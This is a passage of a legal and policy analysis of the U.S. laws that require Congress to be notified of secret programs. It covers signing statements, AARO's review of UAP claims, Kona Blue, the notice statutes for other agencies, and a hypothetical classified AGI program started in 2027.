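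The bill was a harder case for Congress than the funding bar because it would have withheld money for continuing intelligence work to obtain a briefing on a single foreign event. The funding bar withholds money for a new program until the committees learn that the program is about to begin, which they need to know to decide whether to fund it.

Office of Legal Counsel opinions also rely on the President's authority over his subordinates. GAO's *Presidential Signing Statements Accompanying the Fiscal Year 2006 Appropriations Acts* (2007) summarizes the office's view that laws requiring officials to give Congress information are constitutionally suspect because they interfere with that authority. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would make almost every mandatory report to Congress optional. It is more persuasive when Congress tries to bypass the President and deal directly with a junior official.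 Notice of a new SAP goes through the Pentagon's leadership, so the President keeps control of who sends it and how.

The President's argument is strongest in the emergency Bush described in January 2002. If troops capture a codebook during a war, a law that delays its protection for a month could interfere with command of the armed forces, and a court might well side with the President. Even then, officials may be able to avoid the conflict, because they can restrict access to a document immediately without spending appropriated funds on a new program. The argument is much weaker for a new aircraft or missile that will take years to build, because thirty days is a small part of that schedule and the extra delay from a recess is usually tolerable.

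### Trump's repetition of the claim

Trump objected to the funding bar when he signed the appropriations act for fiscal year 2017 on 5 May 2017. He repeated the objection on 28 September 2018 in *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense and Labor, Health and Human* (Trump, 2018). He expected to give notice "in most situations as a matter of comity" but reserved the right to act promptly while protecting extraordinarily sensitive information. Both statements refer to "these sections" although each discusses only section 8009, which suggests that they were adapted from Bush's text.

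Trump's revision removed all mention of war. Bush had written "especially in wartime", presenting war as the main case in which he might act without notice. Trump was also more reserved about some other waiting periods. In the 2018 statement, he interpreted several provisions on military decisions as covering only actions for which advance notice was "feasible".

The Trump administration took an even broader view of secrecy in 2019. A provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 directed the President to let the defense committees read classified presidential memoranda on military operations in cyberspace. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reports that the White House objected because the information might be subject to executive privilege. The committees would have read the memoranda in a secure facility and returned them, so the objection did not depend on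 Congress storing them carelessly.

The 2018 statement is the latest to clearly repeat the objection to notice of SAPs. The White House's *Statement by the President* (2019), on the defense appropriations for fiscal year 2020, objected to advance notice of certain military actions, a related but different complaint. It is unclear whether Barack Obama or Joe Biden ever objected to the funding bar. In June 2026 the newest entry in LegiList's *Signing Statements*, a private directory, was Trump's December 2025 statement on the defense authorization act, so it listed no statement on the appropriations act for fiscal year 2026. The directory may be incomplete.

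### Whether a president has used the claimed power

No SAP is publicly known to have started without notice because of these objections. A president may never use a power he claims in a signing statement. The Pentagon's 2013 instruction set a 30-day notice period even for waived programs, which suggests that officials treated notice as routine while the White House kept its constitutional claim without acting on it.

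In 2007, GAO found that Bush had objected to 160 provisions in the appropriations acts for fiscal year 2006, and it checked whether agencies had complied with 19 of them. The agencies had carried out ten as written and failed to carry out six, and the other three had not yet required any action. Two of the failures were the Pentagon's. It left the costs of the war in Iraq out of a required budget document, and it took 38 days to answer a congressional inquiry that had a 21-day deadline. GAO could not conclude that the signing statements had caused any of the failures.

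Bush objected to 11 provisions, including section 8007, because of his authority over classified information. GAO examined only one of them, a rule on background investigations at the Department of Homeland Security, which the department had followed. GAO's second review that year, *Presidential Signing Statements* (2007), covered ten more provisions, none about SAPs. In the first review, GAO had avoided some provisions because national security would have made the facts hard to obtain. Any check on section 8007 would have faced the same problem.

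The NSA surveillance program is a reason to take the claim seriously, because it shows that Bush's administration was willing to start a secret program first and brief a few congressional leaders afterwards. There is no evidence that the program depended on his later objections to section 8007.

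## Claims that programs on unidentified objects were hidden from Congress

In July 2023 a former intelligence officer, David Grusch, told a House subcommittee under oath that the government had for decades run a secret program to recover and study crashed craft of "non-human" origin. He alleged that such work had escaped normal congressional oversight. No public evidence establishes that the program exists, and the Pentagon denies it. But his claim set off a search for a program that, if it existed, nobody had reported. Section 119 is poorly suited to such cases because it relies on the Pentagon to report its own programs. The search left an unusually detailed public record of who was able to look, what they had access to and where they could get no further.

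### What Grusch saw and what others told him

Grusch, a retired Air Force major, had represented the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, on a Pentagon task force on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the official term for UFOs. According to ABC7's *'Investigate these claims'* (2023), he testified that he learned of the program through his official duties but was refused access to further information about it. The refusal is the main event he reported firsthand.

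Most of the rest came from other people. Grusch said that his sources had long records of government service, and that many had shared photographs, official documents and classified testimony with him and his colleagues. Good Morning America (2023) quoted him as saying, "I am speaking to the facts as I have been told them." His claim that the government had probably known of "non-human" activity since the 1930s, which Merchant (2023) put in the headline of *Whistleblower testifies the government has been catching UFOs for decades*, is also secondhand. He did not claim to have worked on the program. The documents he described could be better evidence than rumor, depending on who wrote them and what they show, but the public has seen none of them.

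### Who was cleared to hear him

Grusch also had trouble finding someone who could lawfully hear everything he had to say. The best source on this is a set of emails and messages released with AARO's *All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office Invitations to Interview Mr. David Grusch* (2024). AARO is the Pentagon office that has investigated UAP since July 2022.

Grusch had taken his claims to the intelligence community's inspector general and to the two intelligence committees. He reportedly withheld some details from the committees because they were not cleared for the programs. In June 2023 a correspondent who wrote as an aide to the Senate Armed Services Committee warned AARO that the inspectors might know something that "Congress as a whole is not aware of". The aide's committee could not question Grusch because the intelligence committees controlled the whistleblower process. If a waived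 SAP was involved, the aide added, "he cannot talk to SASC staff about it because we are not accessed", meaning that the aides who would normally investigate a complaint lacked the special permission needed to hear this one.

Sean Kirkpatrick, AARO's director, was skeptical, writing that he knew every program Grusch had been briefed on and that a person who "found" a program would not know whether it was waived. This counts against Grusch's account, but any witness would face the same problem. Witnesses need to know a program's status to know whom they may tell about it, and a program that nobody has reported may not have an official status.

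The evidence was held in separate places. The intelligence community's inspector general refused to give Kirkpatrick the transcript of Grusch's interview. A congressional aide, apparently from the Senate Intelligence Committee, had "a few program names" from other witnesses who did not want to talk to AARO. Kirkpatrick had the access to check such names against secret records, but weeks later he was still asking for the names. In July he complained that Congress was withholding information from AARO, the office it had created, but the aide denied this.

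AARO reports that it tried repeatedly to interview Grusch between June 2023 and January 2024. He agreed to meet on 14 November 2023 but did not attend. He argued that the law might give AARO a need to know but did not settle procedures with the agencies that owned the information. He also wrote that describing UAP work could expose ordinary SAPs, some of which might be waived under section 119. AARO had already sent him a memorandum from the director of the Pentagon's SAP Central Office authorizing such disclosures, and it sent a similar one from the intelligence community in January 2024. AARO concluded that he had no intention of cooperating.

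The two memoranda answer most of his objections. His objection about secret programs at the Department of Energy and the National Security Council was stronger, because neither memorandum came from those bodies. Whoever was more at fault, AARO completed its review without interviewing the best-known witness.

### What the Pentagon's office found

Congress had ordered the review in December 2022, seven months before Grusch testified. The U.S. Code's *Establishment of All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office* (2023) directs AARO to compile a history of the government's involvement with UAP since 1945 and to itemize any restricted program that officials had not "explicitly and clearly reported to Congress". This requirement is a much more direct way to look for unreported programs than anything in section 119.

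AARO published the first volume of its *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* in March 2024. Its investigators interviewed about 30 people, searched classified and unclassified archives, and questioned executives and scientists at the companies witnesses had named. They also worked with the offices that control secret programs at the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security to compare each alleged program's name, date and location with those of real programs. AARO said these organizations gave it unrestricted access.

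AARO found no evidence that the government or any company had ever possessed extraterrestrial technology. The hidden programs that witnesses described either did not exist, were real programs unrelated to aliens, or, in one case, had been set up without good reason and then closed. AARO attributed the modern allegations largely to a small group who had worked together on UAP since at least 2009 and repeated one another's claims.

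Some of AARO's findings are persuasive because they do not depend on an official's word alone. One witness had seen an object fly strangely at a military facility, and AARO matched the time, place and description he gave to a test of an aircraft or other platform protected by a SAP. Laboratory analysis showed that a supposed piece of an alien craft was an ordinary alloy made mostly of magnesium. Another finding relied on a denial by a former officer who was said to have touched an alien spacecraft. He signed a statement saying he knew of no such craft, and suggested that he might have told someone about touching an F-117 stealth fighter.

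AARO was less precise about the point that matters most for section 119, saying that all the authentic programs had been "appropriately reported to either or both the congressional defense and intelligence committees". Its acting director told reporters at a briefing that the office had found no sign of information "illegally or inappropriately withheld from Congress", according to the Pentagon. A waived SAP known only to a few committee leaders could meet that standard, as could a program whose notice arrived late. AARO did not publish the program names, dates or recipients, so outsiders cannot tell how many members of Congress knew about each program or whether they knew before it started.

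In 2021, officials expanded one of the real programs, a controlled access program (the intelligence community's equivalent of a SAP), to cover the reverse engineering of UAP. AARO found that they had no adequate justification, that the program never recovered anything, and that the proper committees were told. Anyone who heard of this program secondhand could honestly have concluded that the government was studying recovered craft.

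### Kona Blue

AARO's inquiry also found a proposal, Kona Blue, that most of Congress had not known about. Several witnesses described it as a secret compartment at the Department of Homeland Security that hid the recovery of "non-human biologics", but AARO's *History and Origin of KONA BLUE* gives a much less dramatic account.

From 2009 to 2012 the Defense Intelligence Agency ran a research program on advanced aerospace threats, funded by congressional earmarks. Bigelow Aerospace, the main contractor, also investigated UAP and supposed paranormal events. The agency ended the program for lack of merit, and its supporters asked the Department of Homeland Security to take over the work. In 2011 the department's under secretary for science and technology made the proposed successor, Kona Blue, a prospective SAP, based on claims that relevant material existed and needed protection. Six months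 later the deputy secretary rejected it and ordered its immediate termination, which the Department of Homeland Security (2024) dates to 10 February 2012. Kona Blue never received money or material.

Backers of the proposed Kona Blue program believed that other agencies were hiding alien technology. They hoped to move it into a new SAP, where congressional committees could oversee it properly. According to AARO, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Harry Reid asked for the program and raised the prospect of more funding. *Kona Blue Insiders Reveal How U.S. Agencies Allegedly Involved In Legacy UFO* (Sharp, 2024) reports that Homeland Security officials left meetings with two other agencies "convinced" that contractors held such technology under government supervision. This account comes from the proposal's supporters on a specialist UFO news site, and it is at most evidence of what officials believed.

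Kona Blue, a Homeland Security proposal, is a small example of a secret kept without notice to Congress. Witnesses led AARO to it, though they were wrong about what it contained. AARO said nobody reported it to Congress at the time because it never became a SAP and so "did not meet the threshold for congressional reporting". Section 119 would not have covered a Homeland Security program anyway, but the Pentagon's own rules leave the same gap between the start of special controls and formal approval. The Deputy Secretary of Defense officially notified Congress only after AARO found the proposal more than a decade later, and did so "in the spirit of transparency", not because a law required it.

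### Objections to the report

AARO's lack of independence is an obvious weakness. By law its director answers to the Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence and to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who also approves new top-level SAPs. If the Deputy Secretary's department had failed to report a program, AARO would be investigating its own superior. This gives critics a reason to want someone else to check AARO's findings, though it does not make those findings false.

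The Black Vault, a website that publishes released government records, obtained emails showing that the Pentagon tightly controlled the report's presentation and left the Office of the Director of National Intelligence out of it. At a classified briefing on 6 March 2024, congressional staff pressed AARO on whom it had interviewed and which documents it had reviewed. The emails are evidence of careful public relations, but they are not evidence that AARO suppressed a finding.

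The record of a November 2024 House hearing (U.S. Congress, 2024) includes a more specific complaint. Its writer claimed to have seen an intelligence report with clear satellite images of a fast-moving UAP. He told Senate staff, who asked AARO for the report, but the office replied that it had no record of any such imagery. If he is right, AARO's access to records was less complete than it believed. But he described a missing intelligence report, not a hidden program, and outsiders cannot judge what the images showed without seeing them.

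Better access would only partly help AARO rule out a hidden program. AARO could compare an allegation with the programs that control offices knew about, but an office that never registered its program would not appear in those files, and a contractor hiding one would presumably deny it. A search could therefore end with the same result whether the program was well hidden or did not exist. AARO's laboratory tests and matched dates are good evidence against particular stories but weaker evidence that no unreported program exists.

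### The funding bars of 2023

Congress responded with funding limits as well as an inquiry. In June 2023 the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) included limits on UAP funding in section 1104. Separately, section 1646 of the Senate's defense bill would have barred spending on any classified UAP program that officials had not briefed to the relevant committees, congressional leaders and AARO's director. According to the explanatory statement from U.S. Congress (2023), negotiators from the two chambers kept this ban as section 1687 but dropped the requirement to brief AARO.

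The act became law on 22 December 2023. A second restriction, section 7343 in its intelligence division, blocks that division's funds for any UAP activity "protected under any form of special access or restricted access limitation" unless the Director of National Intelligence has informed Congress (U.S. Congress, 2023). Section 1687 sets a similar condition on Pentagon money. Notice must go to the defense and intelligence committees and the four party leaders of the House and Senate, among others.

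The notice-and-wait rule applies once, before a SAP starts, but the new bars applied to activity already under way, even if the program began in 1985. Like the general funding bar on new SAPs, they made the spending itself unlawful. They also covered "any form" of restricted access, which avoids most arguments about whether a compartment or a prospective program counts as a SAP. However, they imposed no 30-day wait, so an office could spend the money as soon as it had briefed Congress.

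Defense contractors can recover some of their own research costs as overhead on government contracts, so a company could study secret material without a Pentagon program or budget line. Section 1687(b) disallows such costs for UAP research unless the company's material and information are made available to the committees and congressional leaders. The U.S. Code reprints this restriction without the main bar in 1687(a), probably because the main bar covered only the funds of that year's act.

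Even so, the bar works only if someone inside the government recognizes that an activity falls under it. The legal definition of UAP includes airborne objects that are "not immediately identifiable", which could describe a foreign drone or a balloon. Officials who had given their project another name, or who sincerely believed it concerned something else, would keep spending. The Pentagon says that no hidden UAP program exists. If that is true, there was no such spending for the bars to stop. It is uncertain whether Congress renewed them.

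### Protection for witnesses

A witness can reveal that a particular program exists, which a funding bar cannot do. Section 1673 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023 allows people to tell AARO about UAP programs regardless of classification or any secrecy agreement they have signed. The Black Vault reproduces the Pentagon's announcement of a form for current and former government employees, service members and contractors with direct knowledge of programs dating back to 1945. The form is only for arranging contact, and witnesses give any classified details later in a secure interview.

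Many potential witnesses evidently did not trust this channel. A House amendment published that June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) would have required a list of any "non-earth origin or exotic" material and protected people who provided information about it, but the House bill that went to the negotiators had no such provision. Lawmakers also remained dissatisfied with AARO. MeriTalk reported that the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 gave the office three more mandates, including expanded briefings to Congress.

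In 2026 the Trump administration opened another channel, the Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters (PURSUE), which collects UAP records from across the government and had released 375 files by mid-September. On 14 September the Pentagon issued a legal waiver for current and former personnel and contractors who take information to PURSUE. According to *Pentagon offers new ‘targeted legal relief’ for UAP whistleblowers* (Vincent, 2026), the waiver overrides the civil and administrative penalties in their nondisclosure agreements and in the separate agreements people sign when they join a SAP.

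The waiver covers only communications with PURSUE's representatives, whom Pentagon spokespeople did not identify when asked. It does not free a contractor to call a senator or brief a committee's cleared staff. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Offers ‘Targeted Legal Relief’ for UAP Whistleblowers* notes that the announcement offers no remedy for past retaliation. The quoted terms also refer to civil and administrative enforcement, not criminal law, although officials described the waiver as explicit authorization to disclose. Like section 1673, the waiver sends witnesses first to the executive branch, which then decides what to pass on to Congress.

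### How an unreported program could come to light

The leads came from witnesses, not from notices under section 119. Inspectors general took some of the witnesses' testimony, and AARO checked their accounts against records that the committees could not search. Each of these routes can fail, because witnesses may be mistaken or fear losing their clearances, an inspector general may keep a transcript confidential, and a record may be missing.

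The law on AARO requires the office to give the chairs and ranking members of the Armed Services and intelligence committees a list of every instance in which someone withheld UAP data from it, because of classification or for any other reason. The committees can then investigate those refusals. The list goes to these members "jointly", as with a waived SAP, and it can include only the instances AARO knows about. It accompanies twice-yearly briefings that, under the 2023 text of the Code, run only until the end of 2026.

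The December 2022 act also provided for the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to audit AARO's historical work and give briefings on it. GAO does not share AARO's conflict of interest, but its access to waived SAPs is uncertain.

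## Notice laws for secret programs outside section 119

If the Department of Homeland Security had approved Kona Blue, a statute other than section 119 would have governed what Congress was told about it. Congress has passed separate notice laws for the Pentagon's lesser access controls, the nuclear weapons agency, the civilian departments and the intelligence agencies, and in March 2022 it added one for the rest of the government. These laws share much of their wording, but they require notice to different people and allow different exceptions. Whether a member of Congress hears of a secret program therefore depends on which body runs it and how officials have labeled it.

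Three of these laws cover different parts of the Department of Energy. Its nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, notifies the defense committees of a new SAP. Its intelligence office notifies the intelligence and appropriations committees and the party leaders. The rest of the department notifies a wider group that includes the committees responsible for energy.

### Controls short of special access

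Section 119a of title 10 applies to Defense Department programs under alternative compensatory control measures (ACCM), which restrict access to classified information without making the work a special access program. PolicyRisk's *Programs Managed Under Alternative Compensatory Control Measures*, a copy of the official text, shows that Congress closely followed section 119. The yearly reports, the 14 days' notice of a change in classification, the 30-day wait and the power to withhold details from the reports are nearly identical in the two sections.

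Congress had enacted section 119a by 2019, the date of the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, but the Code gives no reason for it. If only the SAP label triggered notice, an office could avoid notifying Congress by choosing the lesser label for the same work. Section 119a removes most of that advantage, and the wording it copies from section 119 suggests that this was probably its purpose.

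The main difference is the emergency exception, which lets the Secretary start a program immediately and notify the committees within 10 days. The Secretary can use it only if delay would cause "exceptionally grave damage," so a program's extreme sensitivity alone is not enough.

This exception weakens President Bush's argument that an emergency might leave no time for notice of a new SAP. Under section 119a, the Pentagon can restrict information immediately under ACCM, tell the committees within 10 days, and start a SAP later if those controls prove too weak. His argument still has some merit where ACCM would be inadequate even for a month, but that covers far fewer cases than all wartime emergencies.

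The yearly reports on SAPs under section 119 appear to have lapsed at the end of 2021, but PolicyRisk's copy of section 119a has no similar termination note. On paper, the defense committees now seem to have a firmer right to regular cost figures for the Pentagon's less restricted programs than for its SAPs.

### The 2021 protection for committee access

In December 2021 Congress added a provision to section 119a that covers much more than ACCM. It bars the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from taking "any action that would have the effect of limiting" the defense committees' access to classified programs. The provision protects whatever access the committees had on 27 December 2021 and covers every later program within their jurisdiction, including SAPs and the intelligence agencies' equivalents.

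Congress presumably feared that officials would end the committees' access to programs they could already see, although the statute mentions no incident. The provision changes little for waived SAPs that existed in 2021, because it preserves only the limited access the committees had then. Its effect on newer SAPs is less clear. Read literally, it would stop the Secretary from closing a new SAP to most members of the defense committees, which is what waived status does under the Pentagon's 2024 instruction.

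The Pentagon could reasonably answer that section 119(e) specifically allows it to withhold information, and that courts often let a specific provision prevail over a general one. It could also reasonably argue that a committee has access when its chair and ranking member do. But the power in section 119(e) covers only the contents of certain reports, so the legal basis for excluding members from an entire program is open to doubt for SAPs created since 2021. The 2024 instruction kept the restriction anyway, which suggests that the department does not read the 2021 provision as a ban.

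### Special access programs in other departments

Congress first extended the notice rules beyond defense and nuclear weapons in November 1993, through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1994. The resulting provision, 50 U.S.C. § 3348, covers any department or agency that carries out a SAP, except the Defense Department, the NNSA and the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) mentions SAPs in parts of the Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy Departments, so these are probably the main bodies affected.

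For 25 years the section required departments to send their yearly reports to "Congress" and to notify "appropriate oversight committees" of new programs, a phrase it did not define. Since an amendment in December 2018, the section has named the recipients: congressional leadership, the authorizing and appropriations committees with jurisdiction over the department, the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and the main oversight committee in the House. For a State Department program, those committees together have well over a hundred members.

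Under the waiver in section 3348, a department head may omit information from a report if including it would harm national security, but must then provide the same information, with a justification, to the same committees. At most, the department can replace a line in a written report with a more closely guarded briefing. The drafters may have meant to copy section 119 and forgotten to limit the recipients of the omitted information to chairs and ranking members, or they may equally have decided that civilian departments did not need a waived category. Either way, the text does not let those departments limit notice of a SAP to a few committee leaders.

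Under section 3348, a department head cannot waive the 30-day wait, even in an emergency. The section is therefore stricter on timing than the NNSA's law, under which the NNSA Administrator can waive the wait. But section 3348 has no funding bar, so a department that started a program early would not violate a spending restriction in the section itself.

Its narrow definition of a SAP causes more trouble. The program must be one "established by the head of a department or agency" whom the President has publicly designated to classify information as Secret or Top Secret. Kona Blue was only ever a prospective SAP, so AARO's view that nobody had to report it is consistent with the text. The definition also fits poorly with a program created by the President or the White House staff.

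### The 2022 law for everything else

Congress dealt with that gap on 15 March 2022, when it enacted section 3348a of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*. The section applies to any part of the federal government that the earlier laws on SAPs leave out, again excepting the intelligence agencies. It covers SAPs and "any similar sensitive program", including one that the President directs officials to create, so officials cannot avoid it simply by calling a SAP something else.

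Such a program would most likely be in the White House. The Congressional Research Service refers to SAPs under the authority of the National Security Council, the President's forum for foreign and military policy.

The majority and minority leaders of the Senate and the Speaker and minority leader of the House must receive notice. These four are half of the Gang of Eight. A program may not start until 30 days after they receive it. They are also entitled to yearly reports that describe each program and give its past and estimated future costs, and to a justification for each new program. No official may waive any of these requirements, even for a single sensitive detail.

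The section also bars spending to carry out a program until the head of the responsible body has briefed the four leaders. Unlike the Pentagon's annual funding bar, this one is permanent, and it covers existing programs as well as new ones. On a literal reading, a White House program that had run since 2010 without the leaders being briefed would have had to stop spending in March 2022 until they were.

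Congress's reason for passing the section is unclear. It was title V of a division called "Other Matters" in a large spending act, listed between items on a congressional gold medal and firefighters' pay in the table of contents reproduced by Tax Notes. The section expressly mentions programs created at the President's direction, which suggests that someone in Congress was concerned about the White House, perhaps because of a particular program. But the same act also created new rules for the intelligence agencies' secret programs, so the section may instead have been part of a general effort to close gaps.

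Despite its title, section 3348a may leave some programs uncovered, because it excludes whole government bodies instead of only the programs that other laws cover. Section 3348 applies to any department that carries out at least one SAP, and section 3348a excludes any such department entirely. If the Justice Department runs one properly reported SAP and the President then tells it to start a secret project that does not meet section 3348's definition, neither law clearly covers the second project. A department with no SAPs would have to report the same project to the four leaders. The title is good evidence that Congress did not intend this result, and a court might read the exclusion more narrowly to avoid it, but officials who wanted to keep the project quiet could argue that neither law requires them to report it.

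Enforcement would also be awkward for a program run by the National Security Council's staff. The national security adviser, who works directly for the President, would presumably give the briefing. Presidents have long resisted compulsory disclosure by their closest aides, and the constitutional objections to notice would be stronger here than for a new bomber. Congress can still argue that it may attach conditions to money, and the section's funding bar relies on that argument.

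### Controlled access programs

A "controlled access program", the intelligence agencies' equivalent of a SAP, includes a top-level control system and every compartment and sub-compartment within it. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials may create one only if they find that the information faces an exceptional threat or is exceptionally vulnerable, and that ordinary safeguards are not enough, although Congress can also order a program by statute. Only the Director of National Intelligence and the Principal Deputy Director may create a top-level system, but they can let program managers in the agencies create the compartments and sub-compartments. The Director must validate each program every year or end it.

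Congress was concerned that these controls kept intelligence from people who needed it for their work. In the March 2022 spending act, it required each agency to provide a baseline report on its existing programs, with their start dates, purposes, annual funding and current uses. The act also created a permanent notice law, section 3091a of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*. It requires an agency to notify the intelligence committees, the Appropriations Committees and the four party leaders before creating a controlled access program, compartment or sub-compartment.

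The law is much clearer on that last point than section 119, under which the Pentagon gives advance notice only of new umbrella programs. An intelligence agency must also list its active and recently closed compartments every year. The Director must brief the committees and party leaders on every program at least twice a year, or whenever one of them asks.

The law is weaker on timing because it sets no waiting period. An agency could notify the committees and start the program a few hours later. The committees could ask for a briefing afterward, but they would have had no chance to object beforehand.

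The bill in the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021) would have weakened the duty further by letting the Director waive advance notice of a compartment case by case. The Director would have had to report the waiver within two days, and the agency would have had to send the missing notice within 30 days. The enacted law contains no such waiver. It also requires regular briefings for the full committees, while the bill would have limited them to the intelligence committees' chairs, ranking members and chosen staff.

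But the bill was broader than the final law in one respect, because it would have made the Secretary of Defense copy the intelligence committees on any section 119 report or notice about a SAP connected with intelligence. The final law covers only programs that agencies create or manage under the Director's directive on controlled access. Nine of the 18 intelligence agencies belong to the Defense Department, so a secret project at the NSA might be a controlled access program or a Pentagon SAP. Section 3091a would require notice to the intelligence committees only if it were a controlled access program. For a project under neither label, those committees would have to rely on the general duty to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, which allows for protecting sources and other sensitive matters.

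In December 2024, Congress added a rule on transfers and a bar on funding. Under the funding bar, no money from the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget, may go to a controlled access program or any compartment of one until the agency has sent the required notice. The bar applies only to programs and compartments created since 23 December 2024, so it can't be used to expose older ones.

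The rule on transfers requires an agency to give notice before moving a capability out of a controlled access program, whether into a compartment of another such program, a SAP or anywhere else. Such a move could end the intelligence committees' oversight of the capability. An agency may skip the notice to deal with an urgent counterintelligence problem, such as a suspected spy, or to maintain access during a reorganization.

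### The rules by host body

The table gives the rules for starting a program. The entries on funding bars leave out temporary restrictions in other acts, except the Pentagon's annual one.

| Host body and label | Who must receive notice | Wait | Can an official waive the wait? | Emergency exception | Funding bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, SAPs (section 119) | Defense committees; whether notice to their leaders alone is enough is disputed | 30 days | No express power | None | In annual appropriations acts |
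| Defense Department, ACCM (section 119a) | Defense committees | 30 days | Only in an emergency | Yes, with notice within 10 days | None |
| NNSA, SAPs (section 2426) | Defense committees; their chairs and ranking members if the Administrator waives the wait | 30 days | Yes | None separate from the waiver | None |
| Other departments, SAPs (section 3348) | Congressional leadership, committees with jurisdiction, and two general oversight committees | 30 days | No | None | None |
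| Intelligence agencies, controlled access programs (section 3091a) | Intelligence and Appropriations Committees and four party leaders | None, but notice must come first | Not applicable | None for new programs | Yes, for those created since 23 December 2024 |
| Other bodies, including the White House (section 3348a) | Four party leaders | 30 days | No | None | Yes, until the leaders receive a briefing |

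The 2022 law for other bodies has the strictest rules on money and timing but requires notice to the fewest members of Congress. Ordinary programs under that law are reported to four members by default, fewer than for a waived SAP at the Pentagon, so no official first has to find that wider reporting would harm national security.

There is a case for choosing these four, since they always include both parties and a White House program may not belong to any particular committee. They can also delay or block a spending bill, which few committee chairs can do alone. But they must deal with all of a chamber's business, and the section gives them no staff to study the cost reports they receive. It also does not require anyone to inform the Appropriations Committees. A Speaker who thought a program was a mistake could try to remove its money, but the members who write the spending bills might not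 know the program existed.

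## A classified AGI effort taken through the notice laws

As of December 2026, no classified U.S. program to build AGI was publicly known. An official commission had proposed a national program, a prominent forecaster had predicted one, and the government had publicly set up several AI bodies and projects. A secret program could still exist, because the existence of an unacknowledged SAP is classified. Without a known program, only a hypothetical case can show how the notice laws would apply.

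### Proposals for a national program

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in its annual report that Congress establish and fund a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. *Yeni Soğuk Savaş*, an article by Köse on a Turkish science site, describes the commission as a bipartisan body attached to Congress. The commission also wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress would presumably have created this program by a public law, so its existence would have been public even if most of its work was secret.

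In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, with the executive branch taking the lead. He argued that a start-up could not be trusted to secure and control such a technology alone. He thought the project might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with its large contractors, with the leading researchers moving to a secure site. This is one person's prediction, and its deadline has not passed, but it makes 2027 a reasonable year for a hypothetical program.

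### What the government has set up

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 is the clearest sign that Congress expects the Pentagon to deal with AGI. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026. The committee must forecast technologies that could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and write a policy for adopting and controlling systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. The section does not authorize the committee to build anything. An earlier bill from Senator Mike Rounds (U.S. Senate, 2025) called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The final law dropped AGI from the name and, Lawfare notes, does not define the term.

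The committee's only required report must reach the defense committees by 31 January 2027. Its main text must be public, but it may have a classified annex. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, who co-chairs the committee and submits its report, can also approve a new SAP umbrella. The Deputy Secretary could therefore describe the Pentagon's AGI plans to Congress in general terms while preparing a secret program.

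The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, comes closer to a national research program. It connects AI, supercomputers and the Energy Department's national laboratories to speed up scientific research. According to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, officials compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, and the White House put federal commitments at more than $5 billion. In July 2026 the department announced the first 278 projects, chosen from over 5,000 applications, in fields such as fusion, new materials and quantum computing. Universities lead 168 of them. The mission is public and aims at scientific discovery, so despite the comparison it is not a secret race to AGI.

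The Pentagon has also sought its own computing power, requesting $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The administration wanted to fund this through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain spending with a simple majority. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations panel, later said that Congress was "out of time" to use reconciliation, Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports. It is unclear how much of the money Congress will provide by another route.

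On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, which reports to the President and the White House chief of staff. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, among its other leaders. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not be an AI research laboratory. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, but Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as a body that coordinates law enforcement.

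These bodies could still shape a secret program. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, Michael's office identifies and cultivates new technology that needs SAP protection. Clayton, as Director of National Intelligence, can create a top-level controlled access program for the intelligence agencies. The two officials most likely to sponsor a classified AGI program therefore already work together on AI policy, and they are subject to different notice laws.

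### The Pentagon gives notice on 1 March 2027

Suppose the Pentagon decides to build AGI with a few hundred researchers and a guarded data center. On 1 March 2027, it notifies the defense committees of a new SAP umbrella for the work. Under section 119(f), the program may start on 31 March.

Work under special access controls could have begun long before the notice. The Pentagon's rules normally allow a proposed program up to 210 days in the Transitional Repository, the holding area for projects entering the SAP system. A project that used all 210 days before a 31 March start would have entered on 2 September 2026, six months before the committees heard of it.

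The money might also arrive later than 31 March. If Congress has renewed the annual funding bar and it still counts only days in session, the 30 days would last until late April at four session days a week, and longer with a spring recess. Congress had not settled the fiscal year 2027 defense bills by late 2026. Senator Tim Kaine expected the authorization and spending bills to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the Pentagon is still running on stopgap funding in March, it would probably need special permission from Congress, because stopgap laws normally forbid new projects.

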